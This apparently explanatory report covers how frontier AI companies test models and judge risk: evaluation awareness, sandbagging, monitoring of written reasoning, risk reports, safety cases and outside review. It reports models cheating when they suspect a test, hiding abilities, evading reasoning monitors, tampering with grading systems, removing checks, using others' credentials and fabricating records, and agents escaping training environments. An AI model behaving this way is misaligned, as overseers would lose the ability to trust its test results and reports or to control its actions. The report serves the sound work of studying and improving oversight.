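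To find out whether awareness of being tested causes a model's good behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns inside the model associated with fake or suspicious material. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. We would expect this if the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test. Suppressing these patterns may have other effects too, so the size of the change is hard to interpret.

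*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line at the top saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the findings hold up, a low cheating rate for Fable 5.2 could mean only that it had recognised the test.

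Chinese developers have the same problem. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognize when they are being tested.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour at comparable moments in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). This result is the reverse of the obvious worry, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them.

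The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended more on what they thought the test was about. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model guessed instead that the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that expects prompt injection may well mistake the warning for a malicious instruction.

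Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling the models the correct objective raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, which only approximately matched test cases to real ones. Unlike Hsu and Arnesen, peralice found that a single line about testing had a large effect on one model, but that line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, so the model may have taken it as a hint about the objective.

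*SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots in hazardous situations and found that awareness of being tested didn't systematically affect the results. In one run, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, concluded that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. For each of three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), however, runs with signs of test awareness were less often unsafe. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs with such signs were unsafe, compared with 39% of runs without them. Awareness may not have caused this difference, because a very obvious hazard could both reveal the test and make the model refuse.

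In early December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concluded that, in general, a model's awareness of being tested can make a company overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave. It also noted that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still rank models, but it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each of them, and estimating risk requires that rate.

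OpenAI expects the problem to grow. More capable models are better at detecting made-up data, inconsistent answers from their tools and obstacles that look deliberate, so they may recognize tests that earlier models did not.

### Hiding an ability

Sandbagging is the most serious possibility for capability tests because it could make the catch rate fall to zero. If every model with the dangerous ability in the Bayes example always hid it, every model would get a clean result, and the chance of danger would stay at 20% however many tests the company ran. If half of the dangerous models hid the ability and the test caught 90% of the rest, it would catch 45% of dangerous models overall, and a clean result would leave a 12% chance of danger.

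In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says a model could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities because a person told it to or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A misaligned model might do this to make its release more likely or to be monitored less. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

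There is less public evidence of sandbagging than of evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models often recognised ordinary capability tests as tests, but found no sign in those tests of models saying that their alignment was being checked. A model that recognises a mathematics test has no obvious reason to fail it deliberately, but it might have a reason to fail a test on making a virus.

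Still, the check only covers what models write down. A model that was hiding an ability might hide its reasons too.

### Can testers read what a model is thinking?

Most estimates of evaluation awareness come from a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while it works on a problem. Testers search these notes for remarks such as a suspicion that the task isn't real, and for signs of sandbagging and other deception. This works only as long as the notes reflect what the model is doing.

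In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a study of whether models can deliberately change their written reasoning. They gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with additional instructions, such as to avoid certain words in their reasoning. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. These low rates were an encouraging early result, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning would probably also struggle to keep a plan out.

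The newest of those models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the result is already dated. OpenAI has since acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors. The method is therefore getting weaker on the models for which testers need it most.

Companies don't always show outsiders a model's full reasoning, which also makes test awareness harder to detect. In the robot study, Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, which contained no sign of test awareness, and OpenAI's models returned reasoning too rarely for the researchers to draw conclusions. Most of the runs that showed awareness came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though the other two open-weight models produced some too. The American models could therefore seem less likely to suspect a test only because the researchers saw less of their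 reasoning.

### Why one prompt isn't enough

Anthropic described its doubts about testing on 13 November in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The paper covers tests of whether a model causes or contributes to harm, not tests of capability. But these tests supply many of the key control indicators that companies use to justify releasing a capable model, so flaws in them weaken that justification.

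Anthropic mainly criticizes tests that send a model a single prompt and check whether it refuses. People usually get harmful help by escalating their requests gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may comply by the fifth. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari relays an example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and the aim is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

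In a hypothetical case where a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of messages, and each reply is independent, about 10% of ten-message conversations will contain at least one harmful reply. A user who learns from each refusal would probably get harmful replies more often. A single-prompt test would measure only the 1% rate, and so underestimate the risk.

High refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly but fail people who need help. Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers, which makes it harder to pass a test by refusing everything. Test questions that leaked into the training data cause a similar error, because a model can recognise them and give the approved answer.

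Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the answers as well. Anthropic found that these judges may overlook harmful information and give higher scores to longer replies and to models from their own company. A judge might pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. In TASTE, a test Anthropic introduced in August to measure how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging proposals is harder than spotting a harmful reply, but the result is a good reason to check AI judges against people, as Anthropic recommends.

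Safer testing can make the results less informative. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models internet access. This was sensible, but a model that needs the internet to do something dangerous can't show that ability in a closed environment. The model may also infer from the missing connection that it is in a test.

### What has been shown to help

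Some remedies have evidence behind them, and others are just good advice so far.

| Flaw | Effect on the estimate of danger | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few hard tasks | Too low, and noisy near the top | Longer tasks | METR's new tasks extended the range to about a working week |
| Weak supporting software | Too low | Better software | GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
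| Lenient automatic scoring | Too high | Review by people | Developers' judgement cut one time horizon to about a sixth |
| Cheating by the model | Either direction | Reporting the result under each scoring rule | Shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it |
| Question format | Mostly noise | Varied formats and stated uncertainty | Standard statistical practice |
| Single prompts | Too low | Simulated conversations | Recommended by Anthropic from experience |
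| Evaluation awareness | Either direction | Tests built from real use | Models suspect a test about as rarely as in real use |
| Sandbagging | Too low | More realistic tests, and evidence from outside the tests | Little so far |

Of the remedies for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, simulated deployment has the best evidence behind it. Researchers take real conversations, remove identifying details, and have a new model continue them. For agent tasks, another language model stands in for the tools, using a copy of the files and a record of the original session to produce plausible responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulated deployment, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in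 real use.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring dangerous abilities. Very few ordinary users ask for help with a biological weapon, so a sample of ordinary conversations will rarely test for it. OpenAI also admits that inconsistent responses from the simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that the simulation has to improve as models do. Outside testers generally can't use the method, because OpenAI and other companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

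Developers can at least check whether their tests look artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), where the developer expected more suspicion and thought it might even be useful. Similar rates are weaker evidence for trusting the results than a large difference would have been for distrusting them, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

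Companies can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Most tests lack evidence of such a link, although here the evidence comes from the company itself and covers only failures that someone had noticed.

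OpenAI looks for previously unseen failures by giving AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents can change the task, watch what happens and try again. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way, and made up replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search should catch more failures than a fixed list of questions. But it can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the agents are looking for the worst cases. And when they find nothing, the company still has to judge how thorough the search was.

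## How do companies judge risk when they lack reliable numbers?

Frontier AI companies mostly judge risk in words. When tests can't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, OpenAI has repeatedly assumed that it does and applied the stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets out its evidence in long risk reports and gives each threat a rating such as "very low" or "low". Both methods lead to a decision, but neither produces a probability, so an outsider can't check the result against a risk tolerance.

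### Treating a threshold as reached

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its High threshold for biology. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards for that level. In February 2026, it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in that area.

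Under this precautionary rule, a company adds safeguards unless its tests show that the model lacks the ability, whereas under an ordinary threshold it adds them only once tests show that the model has it. Tests are much better at finding an ability than at ruling one out, so the choice of rule can determine whether a model near the threshold gets safeguards.

Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. With invented figures of $20 million for C and $1 billion for H, the company should act once p passes 2%. The decision is the same whether p is 5% or 60%, which makes the rule attractive to a company with poor estimates.

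The rule protects against tests that miss an ability, whether because the testers used weak tools or because the model held back. It doesn't protect against dangers that nobody suspected or ensure that the safeguards work.

It also doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been slightly short of High or well past it, and safeguards that are ample in the first case may be too weak in the second. If OpenAI rates several more models High, outsiders can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the tests less conclusive. And a company that has already accepted the safeguards has less reason to pay for an uplift trial that would settle the question.

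Companies face the same uncertainty again at the next threshold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical level for cybersecurity. Caution also becomes more burdensome at each higher level.

Anthropic's old policy required a written case that it had dealt with the risk of sabotage by its models only once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains that, as a precaution, the company decided to write one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. GovAI notes that the February 2026 policy no longer commits Anthropic to such a case, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

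### Inside an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's activities, including models that only its staff use, whereas a system card covers a newly released model. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, which safeguards it has, and how much risk it thinks remains. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats and focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

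| Threat | Evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 | Safeguards credited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with wide access inside an organisation | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; too weak at deception to invalidate the tests | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits of the model's aims | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research in key fields | Good at long software tasks, but far from automating research fully | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | "Very low" |
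| Known chemical and biological weapons | High levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry | Filters, rewards for people who find flaws, vetting of exempt users, protection of the weights | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups make them | Continued monitoring of ability | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

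Novel weapons have the highest rating and the weakest protection. Monitoring a model's ability can warn the company, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model. Anthropic says it could later extend its filters for known weapons to cover novel ones.

The sabotage argument is the most detailed. Anthropic considers eight routes to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, and interference with the training of later models. It then makes four claims about Opus 4.6:

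- Experience with earlier models and with the training process gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests before release found no such goals, apart from limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.
- The model couldn't have undermined those tests.
- The model has little ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to carry out long software projects.

Finally, Anthropic adds its monitoring and security controls and assesses each route in turn.

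Much of the case that Opus 4.6 has safe intentions depends on the model being unable to undermine the tests. If it could recognise them and fake good behaviour, the clean results would be very weak evidence. Its successors may be able to do this.

Anthropic also distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be small even when absolute risk is large. For example, if five companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one may change almost nothing, even though the five together do great damage. According to GovAI, when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate governance body) must approve the report.

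Anthropic ends the summary of its February report by concluding that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. It is weighing a risk to everyone against benefits that include its own continued influence, and it gives no figure for either.

The verdict on known weapons had a more practical weakness, because it relied on filters that didn't cover all of Anthropic's traffic. These filters block dangerous answers as the model produces them. But from May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Few of them are likely to have wanted a weapon, so the added risk may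 have been small. Still, Anthropic's February rating described the filters as designed and didn't account for this gap.

### From "very low" to "low"

A rating in words can stay the same even when a company thinks the risk has risen. Anthropic described the risk of sabotage in almost the same words for about a year. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible", and the company repeated the phrase with slight changes for Opus 4.6. It kept that wording for Opus 4.7, even though it judged the risk to be higher than for older models.

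Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" on 14 August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change came after the release of Claude Opus 5 and before that of Opus 5.5. The new risk report covered the period up to 15 July, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on it, so Anthropic changed the rating before it had assessed Opus 5 in a risk report. Its most capable model at that date was an internal one called Model 2, which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5.

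The incidents weakened two parts of the earlier argument. Anthropic's tests had reached real outside systems, so they were less reliably isolated than the company had assumed. It had also seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company's later investigation found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Raising the rating by one step seems a fair response to this mixed evidence, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that step means the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

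Anthropic had also renamed the threat from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, so some of the change may come from a difference in what the category includes.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much room for interpretation verbal estimates leave. It divides its argument into eight claims. The most worrying possibility is that a model is severely misaligned across most situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely", but thinks that if it were true, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the model not being misaligned in this way.

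Four kinds of evidence support that judgement. Anthropic thinks its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". It thinks its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its review of how it trained the current models each make the misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

To combine these phrases, we have to invent numbers for them. Suppose we start from even odds. Evidence that makes something "unlikely" might reduce its chance to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and evidence that makes it "somewhat unlikely" might reduce it to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

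1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64.

That is a chance of about 1.5%. If the safeguards have a 60% chance of preventing the harm, 0.6% remains.

But experience with earlier models comes largely from the same sorts of test as the current assessment, so if models can recognise those tests, both kinds of evidence fail. In the worst case, all four kinds of evidence overlap completely and the chance stays at 20%, or 8% after safeguards. Anthropic's other claims would lower both figures, since a misaligned model may lack the skill or opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Even so, the same verbal argument fits answers that differ by a factor of 13. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

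The February report contains one useful number, which measures the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, for example from 2% to 3%. The company calls the chance that its models cause such an increase "very low" but doesn't give a number for it.

### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

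These statements can both be true because the threshold has two conditions. Under the February version of Anthropic's policy, a model had to significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the resulting weapons had to have the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Mythos 5 appears to meet the first condition, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on whether its help extends to weapons that destructive. A model might save an expert team months of ordinary laboratory work without bringing the team much closer to such a weapon.

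Researchers can measure whether a model solves virology problems, but they can't safely have a team try to build a new pandemic agent and count how often it succeeds. There are also no past attacks of this kind to learn from. Experts therefore have to judge how much a model that does well on the available tests would help a real team. In February, Anthropic called the whole threat "inherently uncertain".

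At that time, Anthropic's main reason for thinking Opus 4.6 was below the threshold was that the model couldn't give uplift to already well-resourced groups. By June, the company could no longer say this so simply about Mythos 5. It reached the same verdict, but this now depended on a finer distinction between kinds of help. The verdict could still be right, but a mistake by a few experts could more easily make it wrong.

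Under the rule OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent, Anthropic would have had to ask whether it could rule out that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Ruling this out is much harder for a model that already gives significant help to capable groups. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold since February, listing the new version among its policy changes in August, so its successive verdicts on novel weapons aren't all based on the same threshold.

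### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated AI research more than once. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 replaced this with a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By the summer, the threshold was either a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due to AI, or models that could replace the entire research staff.

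For the February verdict, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer be used to measure how close the models were to replacing a researcher. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, the risk that it or a weaker model would automate any kind of research was very low.

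Surveying people who used the model every day was a sensible way to learn about work that no test covers. But the survey had only 16 answers, the respondents worked for the company that wanted the verdict, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion.

In August, Anthropic judged that the doubling still hadn't happened, but it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, and Anthropic thought its models were speeding up its work. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research to "low", from "very low" in February. Webull relays that Anthropic's most concrete tests were again becoming less able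 to measure progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the score doesn't track overall ability closely.

Anthropic has since reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, a figure quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. We can use this figure to estimate how much AI speeds up research. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is about 1.35 for f = 26%. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

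The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead and may let the company try more ideas at once. It could be smaller, because people supervise the tasks that Claude leads and because experiments have to wait for computing power. The 26% figure is consistent with Anthropic's verdict but isn't enough to confirm it.

The doubling test is closer to what people fear than the old comparison with a junior researcher, because it concerns actual progress. But a company can confirm a sustained doubling only after it has lasted a while, and by then other dangerous abilities may have been arriving at twice the usual speed. Anthropic's staff also have to judge how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from extra money, people and computing power.

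### The arguments in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. A frontier AI developer usually has three possible arguments: the model cannot do the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model would not try. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report combined all three by examining Claude Opus 4's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

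The simplest argument is that a model cannot do something. A company only has to show that the model fails by a wide margin, without having to understand the model's aims or trust a filter. Anthropic expects early cases about sabotage to rely heavily on this argument. But it gets weaker as scores rise, and more testing cannot restore it once a model clearly has the ability. The company then needs to show that its controls or the model's intentions keep the risk acceptably low.

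Engineers can improve safeguards, for example by repairing a filter that fails, whereas it is hard to remove an ability from a finished model. But a more capable model may also be better at finding gaps in its safeguards, and companies don't always cover every use. In its October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reports.

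The argument that a model would not try to cause harm matters most when the model is able to cause harm and might get past the safeguards. Evidence for this argument comes from tests of the model's behaviour, study of its internal workings and knowledge of how the company trained it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the behavioural evidence. Anthropic's filing also describes incidents in which models tried to interfere with the systems used to grade or oversee them, and others in which AI systems assigned to assess other models themselves misbehaved.

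Giving a model good goals does little to prevent misuse. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, and a clever user may disguise a harmful request as a legitimate one. A safety case about weapons therefore has to rely mostly on the model's limited ability or on safeguards, even if the developer has solved the problem of misaligned goals.

A case that uses all three arguments is stronger if they would fail for different reasons. But AI companies increasingly use their models to write the monitoring software, test new models and do safety research. A misaligned model could then weaken the safeguards and distort the evidence about its own ability and intentions. Anthropic recognises this in its policy and recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Its August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment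 assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI applied this idea to reinforcement learning, the stage at which its own agents had recently escaped. It proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run.

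The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational practices and investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would clean their training data with AI agents and human reviewers, and avoid rewarding models that complete tasks in unintended ways. They would have partly trained models attack the closed environments to find gaps. A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it led to harm, and developers would keep records of what the agents did in storage that nobody can alter.

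To keep a model's written reasoning useful, OpenAI also suggests not showing it to automated graders, because a model rewarded for acceptable thoughts may learn to hide the others. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which they would block further progress. This is one of the few cases where a measured value would stop the work.

Most of the other items are good practices, but a list of good practices falls short of a safety case. In aviation, a safety case has to connect the precautions to an acceptable rate of accidents. A developer that followed OpenAI's guidelines could show that a monitor exists and that people have attacked the closed environment, but it would still have to judge whether this was enough. The guidelines also leave out internal use and public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the guidelines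 would be sufficient but thinks that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

In November, OpenAI said it relies more on closed environments and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's intentions. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well. OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

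OpenAI has looked for a number to base these judgements on. In December it proposed limits on capability that would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Governments could use it to set a precise limit, but it would not measure how dangerous the models above or below that limit are.

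A company can also judge whether a new model is riskier than the last one, which is easier because it doesn't require an estimate of absolute risk. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its authority. This approach assumes that the earlier model was safe enough, and a company that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could miss a series of small declines in safety.

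### Verdicts at the other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI report their conclusions in other forms. The table compares them with the two companies discussed so far.

| Company | What the verdict describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The capability level at which it treats the model | GPT-5.3-Codex: High for cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | The risk that remains, and whether the model has crossed a threshold | August 2026: "low" for misalignment |
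| Google DeepMind | Whether the model has reached a warning level or a capability threshold | Gemini 3.1 Pro: below the warning level for biological and chemical weapons |
| Meta | Risk before and after safeguards | Muse Spark: high before, moderate or lower after, for biological and chemical weapons |
| xAI | Test results, with no overall risk level | Grok 4.1 |

Meta's format makes it easiest to see what the safeguards are supposed to achieve, because it rates the risk both before and after they are applied. If the safeguards failed, readers would know that Meta considered the risk without them high. Anthropic explains far more of its reasoning, but it gives each threat a one-word rating that already takes safeguards into account.

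Google DeepMind sets a warning level below the real threshold, which addresses the same problem as OpenAI's precautionary rule. When a model reaches the warning level, one or more of Google's internal councils review and approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. The warning level works only if the margin between it and the real threshold is wider than the error in the tests.

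xAI leaves readers to draw their own conclusions from the scores. Its framework does set numerical limits for some risks, so a reader can check whether a model stayed within them. That is more precise than a word such as "low", but a score below a limit is reassuring only if somebody has shown that the limit corresponds to an acceptable risk.

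## Can outsiders check the companies' assessments?

Outsiders can check part of what a frontier AI company claims about risk, and by December 2026 some were doing so while working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They can test the model, review the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, or audit whether the company followed its own policy. Each check needs different access and catches different mistakes.

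| Check | Question | Access needed | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do, and do the safeguards hold? | The model, ideally without its refusals and with its full written reasoning | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, government institutes |
| Review of the reasoning | Does the evidence support the company's verdict? | The unredacted risk report and the data behind it | METR and SecureBio, for Anthropic |
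| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its policy promises? | Logs, internal records and staff | Reviewers the company hires; auditors under Illinois law from 2028 |

### Testing the model

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This is good access by the field's standards, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. An approval right mainly reduces the credibility of favourable findings, because readers know that the company could have blocked unfavourable ones.

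METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on internal models and private information from four companies, none of which had the right to approve its publication. But METR warns that this pilot study wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

Government institutes also test models before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart did with GPT-5.5. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation because no British law requires them to hand over a model. Its tests provide evidence of what a model can do, but the company still decides how much risk that implies.

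Testing a finished model also misses what happened during its development. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use, which a tester with access only to the model can't check. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument.

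Some outsiders have tested the companies' monitors. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in a similar exercise at OpenAI. This is some of the most useful outside work so far because the companies can fix each flaw the testers find, though it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

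### Reviewing the reasoning

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared the draft both with and without its redactions, so METR could judge what the redactions kept from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

A reviewer of this kind looks for weak points in the company's argument, which takes far less work than building an independent case about the risk. This method is good at finding bad inferences, but it is likely to miss threats that the company never thought of.

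In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published its assessment of both versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly in the later version, though more analysis would have helped in places.

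The two organisations disagreed more sharply about automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", mainly because of its survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people calibrate their answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a blank answer from one person, or 6% of the sample, as a no.

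Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate research. METR's more basic objection was that models could also be dangerous if they greatly sped up research without automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign, months after release, that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Anthropic then planned changes to the section, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

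So Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion with a poor argument. This matters because the company will use the same kind of argument for later models, when it may not also have months of harmless use as evidence.

Reviews also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November. The report covered events up to 15 July, so readers waited more than three months for an outside opinion on some of them. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

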